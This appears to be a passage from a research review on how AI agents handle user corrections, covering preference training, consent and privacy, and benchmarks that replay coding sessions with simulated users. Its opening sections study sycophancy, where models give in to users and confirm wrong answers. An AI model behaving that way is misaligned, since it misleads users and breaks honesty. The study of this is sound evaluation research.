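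Sycophancy is agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that it often gets worse during preference training and gives a theory of how flaws in human feedback can cause this. Models can also learn sycophancy from training data in which the user is always right. In the data used in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a user offers the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. Models trained this way also confirm wrong answers, a result the paper credits to earlier work by Azarbal and colleagues.

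Jin and colleagues had no logs of real users for maths, so they simulated users who pointed out a faulty step in solutions that human annotators had already marked as wrong. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the simulated user never objected to a correct step, so the training gave the model no reason to check whether an objection was justified.

### Safeguards against giving in

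A test of how models respond to corrections needs to include mistaken ones, or a model that always gives in will look perfect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separately counts changes from a right answer to a wrong one (regressive sycophancy) and from a wrong answer to a right one (progressive sycophancy). In both cases, a model writes the objection and supports it with an invented academic paper, so the presence of a citation doesn't distinguish good objections from bad ones. Real users seldom write such elaborate objections, so a version with short ones would be closer to ordinary use.

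*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that steering a model's internal activity away from sycophancy can also suppress useful self-correction, so making a model more stubborn isn't enough. The strength of this effect depends on how much the model may write before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even an objection with no information can help it find its own mistake. Developers could apply the steering only when the model's first answer was probably right, but the paper finds that this works only as well as the model can judge its own answers.

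*Pigeonholing* (2026) proposes jointly training models to correct their own mistakes over several attempts and to resist users' mistakes. Coding agents often have a simpler option, which is to check whether the user is right. If a user writes "submit button still does nothing", the agent can test the button before it apologises or disagrees.

Other safeguards work on the data. Shi and colleagues told the models that wrote the preferred replies, "The response should be safe", and used a moderation filter to remove some conversations, but warn that this isn't foolproof. Jin and colleagues' reward model can reject harmful revisions, though it may also reject valid corrections that it fails to recognize. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest, but don't test, adding principles for interpreting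 user messages to the rescoring prompt.

### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users gave their consent, but someone correcting an assistant at work may not realise that the message could change the model. Corrections often contain details the assistant lacked, such as a client's name or an error from private code. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how developers use such data. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on people's conversations may leak private information, and ask others to use their method only for research.

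Sharing a model between users might also spread their private details. Wang and colleagues keep users' sessions separate on the server, but in their fastest setup all three users' messages update the same weights, which is also how one user's corrections can help another.

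## Tests that replay recorded coding sessions

Logged corrections can also be used to test new agents. A recorded session contains a real task and everything the user wrote, so testers can give a new agent the same task and see how it handles the same corrections. However, each correction responds to something the old agent did, so it may not fit what the new agent does.

### Why a recorded correction may not fit

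In the budget example, the user wrote "no, the other one" because the assistant had opened the 2025 file. If a new assistant opens the correct 2026 file straight away, it still receives the recorded instruction to switch files, so a literal replay penalises the better assistant. A new assistant can also make a mistake that the old one never made, and the recording has no message correcting it.

A mismatch is more likely in long sessions because a new agent can depart from the recording at any tool call. *PersonaForge* (2026), a framework for simulating users of agents, counted an average of about 99 tool calls in sessions with several user messages.

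WildBench avoids the problem because the new model writes only one reply to a recorded conversation. SWE-Together, SWE-INTERACT and SWE-WhatIf let a new agent do the whole task while a simulated user responds to its work. These three tests differ mainly in how that user decides what to say.

### Releasing the original messages on cue

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,260 recorded sessions and kept 109, about 1%. Forty-eight of those kept come from Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat collection. The filters removed sessions that lacked several user messages or real code changes, and sessions whose results depended on something outside the repository, such as a live service. The remaining tasks have clear goals and checkable results, so they include little of the open-ended work in which users discover what they want as they go.

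For each session, a model writes instructions for the simulated user that describe what the original user wanted and the conditions that led to each follow-up. After every turn, the simulator reads a summary of the new agent's work and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. For example, if the original user complained about a missing test, the simulator should complain only if the new agent leaves it out too. The simulator can't interrupt a turn, so the benchmark has none of the mid-task messages that InterruptBench tests.

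A judge model scores the final code against a weighted list of goals, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1. A separate score counts how much correction the agent needed:

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

In a correction, the user says that the work is wrong or incomplete, while in a nudge the user only hints at doubt. One correction and two nudges give a score of 1.4. New requirements don't count, so this measure is narrower than pushback in SWE-chat.

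| Agent's model | Runs passed | User Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The two columns have a correlation of −0.92, which Wu and colleagues interpret to mean that stronger agents need less steering. The models at the top and bottom of the table produce most of that correlation. In the middle, both GLM models passed less often than GPT-5.5 but needed slightly less correction. With only seven models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.99 to −0.54. Some correlation is inevitable, because the same mistake can draw a correction and, if the agent never fixes it, make the run fail.

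The pass rates have a practical ceiling well below 100%. The code from the original sessions passed only 78% of the 93 tasks where the researchers could extract it. About a third of the goals it missed concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which code alone can't show. The ceiling may be one reason newer models haven't pulled far ahead. In October 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.5%.

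To check the simulator's realism, four annotators compared 156 replays with the recorded sessions and guessed which had the real user. They wrongly picked the replay in 46% of 312 judgments, with a confidence interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. The interval includes 50%, the rate expected from chance, so the test doesn't show that they could tell the two apart. But it also doesn't rule out that they could identify the real user almost 60% of the time.

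*SWE-WhatIf* later used a model, GPT-6 Luna, as the judge in the same kind of comparison and got a very different result. The model's accuracy with SWE-Together's simulator was 47.8 percentage points away from chance, which almost certainly means it identified the real user about 98% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the replays in *SWE-WhatIf* came from a different agent that was instructed to repeat the old agent's mistakes. Still, the annotators' result is weak grounds for treating the simulated messages as human.

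### Revealing a specification piece by piece

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the replay problem by using a simulated user instead of recorded sessions. It takes 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks and gives the full specification to the simulated user instead of the agent. The user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's code, and raises one problem at a time. Its short, casual messages imitate those of SWE-chat's expert nitpickers.

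Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it got the whole specification at once and 26.7% when it worked with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Both took more than three times as many steps with the simulated user. The other three models also did worse, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by less than three percentage points.

A comparison with a neutral user suggests that the terse user is not to blame for this drop. The neutral user has a generic prompt to explain the requirements when asked, and tends to reveal much more at the start. In the table, Claude Opus 4.7 plays both users, whereas the figures above are averages over two simulators.

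| Agent's model | Full specification | Neutral user | Terse user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

Opus 4.8 lost 21 points with the neutral user and 28 with the terse user. The seven-point difference is five tasks out of 75 and could be noise, because each figure comes from a single run. The terse user also reveals information more slowly than the neutral one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

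Some failures aren't the agent's fault. In one task, the hidden tests called a function with one argument, relying on a default value that the simulated user had never mentioned. When GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, such missing requirements made up about 12% of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%, while technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. If these labels are roughly right, agents forget what the user said more often than they misunderstand it.

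The simulated corrections are also easier to interpret than many real ones. The simulator's prompt includes the example "i need 'NewBufferPool', not 'NewPool'" and an instruction to give the exact form of whatever is missing. The example is casually worded but includes both the mistake and the fix. An agent that handles such messages well might still fail on a vague correction like "no, the other one".

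### Modelling what the user wanted

*SWE-WhatIf*, the newest of the three, from November 2026, goes back to recorded sessions but doesn't depend on the original messages. Claude Opus 5.5 turns each session into a set of intents, which are the outcomes or information the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for judging whether the agent satisfied it, and may have conditions under which the user raises or drops it.

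One recorded user asked for a small change to a command's help text and then for a review. The review suggested adding a hint for people who use the command, and the user asked for the hint. The simulated version of this user is therefore set to ask for the hint only if a review suggests it. In two replays with the same new agent, the simulated user asked for the hint only in the one where the agent's review suggested it. The simulated user also objected to a fault in the agent's first attempt because that attempt failed one of the criteria.

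The researchers compared this simulator with three others on 89 sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from a newer release of SWE-chat. A judge model rated from 0 to 100 how closely each simulated reply matched the real user's in content and style. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three replies in a row, compared with 51.3 and 40.4 for SWE-Together. The small lead on single replies came mostly from style, since the content scores were almost the same (49.5 and 49.0). SWE-Together's simulator had the user's later messages in its prompt, so it is surprising that its content score wasn't higher.

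A simulator also has to react differently when the agent behaves differently. To test this, the researchers ran one agent with instructions to repeat the actions that the original user had objected to, and another with instructions to avoid them. They scored each replay as

$$\text{score} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1}$$

where $s$ is the percentage of goals met, and $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of follow-ups from the real and simulated users. Suppose the real user sent five follow-ups and a replay meets 80% of the goals. It scores 120 if the simulated user needs three follow-ups and 48 if it needs nine. With a good simulator, the agent that avoids the old mistakes should usually score higher.

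The table averages the similarity scores for single replies and sequences of three. The win rate is for the agent that avoids the mistakes, and ties count as half a win.

| Simulator | Similarity, recorded sessions | Similarity, reworded sessions | Win rate | Replays with a passive turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% | 5.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% | 96.1% |
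| SWE-INTERACT | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% | 3.4% |
| Goals only | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% | 1.7% |

With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the mistakes won on 52 tasks, lost on 23 and tied on 14. None of the other three simulators produced a win rate reliably above 50%. The researchers tested each simulator only against chance, not against the others, so SWE-WhatIf's lead over SWE-Together is less certain. SWE-INTERACT's simulator was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't inspect the code, as it does in its own benchmark.

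In 96.1% of SWE-Together replays, the simulator had at least one passive turn, in which it let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in, or carried on after the real user had stopped. When the new agent left the recorded path, the simulator often had no message that fitted. The figure may overstate the problem, because the simulator had to reply after every turn here, whereas it can stay silent in SWE-Together's own setup. Some of the passive turns may be replies it wrote only because it could not stay silent.

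If new mistakes do go unchallenged, SWE-Together's correction scores are too low for agents that fail in unfamiliar ways. SWE-WhatIf has the opposite weakness, because in 52.2% of its replays the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested. This could make an agent look more troublesome than it is. The 52.2% figure is based on a Claude model's labels, which agreed only moderately well with one author's labels (a kappa of 0.65).

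The researchers also had 16 people judge simulated versions of themselves. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five found their simulated selves more formal or wordier than they are, even though the simulator had statistics on the length and style of their own messages.

The paper argues that its ranking of five coding models is closer to real users' experience than SWE-Together's. The paper's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.80 with Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, compared with 0.60 for SWE-Together's. With five models, that difference is equivalent to one pair of models being in a different order.

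### Needing few corrections and using them well

An agent can score well on these benchmarks by making few mistakes or by responding well when a user points them out. Suppose an agent makes $m$ mistakes that the user objects to, and each correction succeeds with probability $p$. If the user repeats a correction until it works, the expected number of corrections per mistake is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

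so the agent needs $m/p$ corrections in total. An agent that makes two mistakes and fixes both at once needs two corrections. So does an agent that makes one mistake and usually needs to hear about it twice.

MiniMax-2.7's correction score is 57% higher than Opus 4.8's. Under this simple model, it could have made 57% more mistakes and acted properly on corrections just as often, or made the same number of mistakes and acted properly on each correction only 64% as often. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

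The number of corrections is even harder to interpret when the simulated user can give up. In SWE-WhatIf, the user abandons a request after four turns without progress, so an agent that never understands a correction may receive fewer corrections than one that slowly gets it right.

SWE-INTERACT reduces the problem by withholding requirements from every agent, but some agents work out more of them on their own. In a task about matching author records, GPT-5.5's first plan covered 96 of 100 points on a checklist of the hidden requirements and Gemini 3.5 Flash's covered 19, so even before the user had corrected anything, the two agents needed different amounts of help.

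Counting successful repairs per correction would be better, but the comparison would still be unfair, because a strong agent avoids the easy mistakes and the corrections it receives probably concern harder problems. To compare how well agents use corrections, researchers have to give them the same mistake to repair.

### A paired test of wording

A paired test could measure whether human wording itself causes trouble. It would work like this:

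1. Sample real corrections from recorded sessions, including ones the original agent handled well.
2. Restore the conversation and the files to the moment before each correction, with the old agent's mistake in place.
3. Prepare a polished version of the correction that contains the same information.
4. Start the new agent from the same point several times with each version.
5. Check whether its next turn does what the user wanted without undoing work that was already right.

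The third step is the hardest, because polishing a terse message easily adds information. The budget example needs three versions:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Human | "no, the other one" |
| Polished, same information | "No, I meant the other one, please." |
| Explicit | "Please open the 2026 budget file instead." |

If the agent does better with the polished message than with the human one, that would show that wording affects the result. If it does better with the explicit message than with the polished one, that would show that it has trouble working out what "the other one" refers to. Comparing only the human and explicit messages would combine the two effects. People who have read the session should check that the human and polished messages mean the same thing, and say what they think the user wants. If they can't tell, the agent should ask the user what they meant.

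For $N$ corrections, the effect of wording is

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(s_i^{\text{polished}} - s_i^{\text{human}}\right)$$

where each $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on correction $i$. Suppose an agent runs once on each version of 200 corrections. It succeeds only with the polished version in 30 cases and only with the human version in 14, and the versions give the same result in the rest. Then $D$ is 16/200, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that a few hundred corrections could reveal a moderate effect.

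The same test could help show whether synthetic training messages are the cause. If they are, $D$ should be larger for an assistant trained on them than for an otherwise identical one trained on human messages.

In this test, the new agent has to continue from another model's mistake, which it might never have made and may handle differently from its own mistakes. Repeating the test with the new agent's own mistakes would show how much this affects the results.

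### Studies that come close

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on users' corrections. *SWE-WhatIf* includes paraphrases of whole sessions, which are some of the materials needed, but uses them to score simulators rather than agents. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) has a similar design, giving an agent the same repair information as prose or as labelled fields, but the feedback comes from an automatic checker.

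*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varies how a simulated developer talks about a bug. In 50 tasks, the developer either was always clear and right about the cause, or changed from turn to turn and was sometimes vague or wrong. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model solves a task in fewer turns. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.656 with the clear developer and 0.580 with the changeable one. Claude Opus 5 also fell, from 0.688 to 0.668, but Kimi K3 rose from 0.428 to 0.470. A wrong diagnosis changes the content of a message as well as its wording, so these results don't measure the effect of wording alone.

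The closest paired tests compare versions of the opening request. *RealSWE* (2026) uses 381 coding tasks, each with several versions of the request that vary in information and style but have the same solution. Style had small effects that differed between models. Stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the request helped significantly.

Polished wording can even lower performance. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, rewriting requests formally lowered scores by 13.9 and 12.2 points on two benchmarks, while casual rewriting had no significant effect. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) fine-tuned a small model on messages to human customer-service staff and tested it on messages to chatbots, which were blunter and less grammatical. When Claude rewrote the chatbot messages to resemble the training data, the model's accuracy at recognising what users wanted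 fell by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting lost useful details.

These results give little reason to expect a large penalty for casual wording in an opening request. They are weaker evidence about corrections, because an opening request usually has to be understandable on its own, whereas the meaning of a correction can depend almost entirely on the conversation before it.
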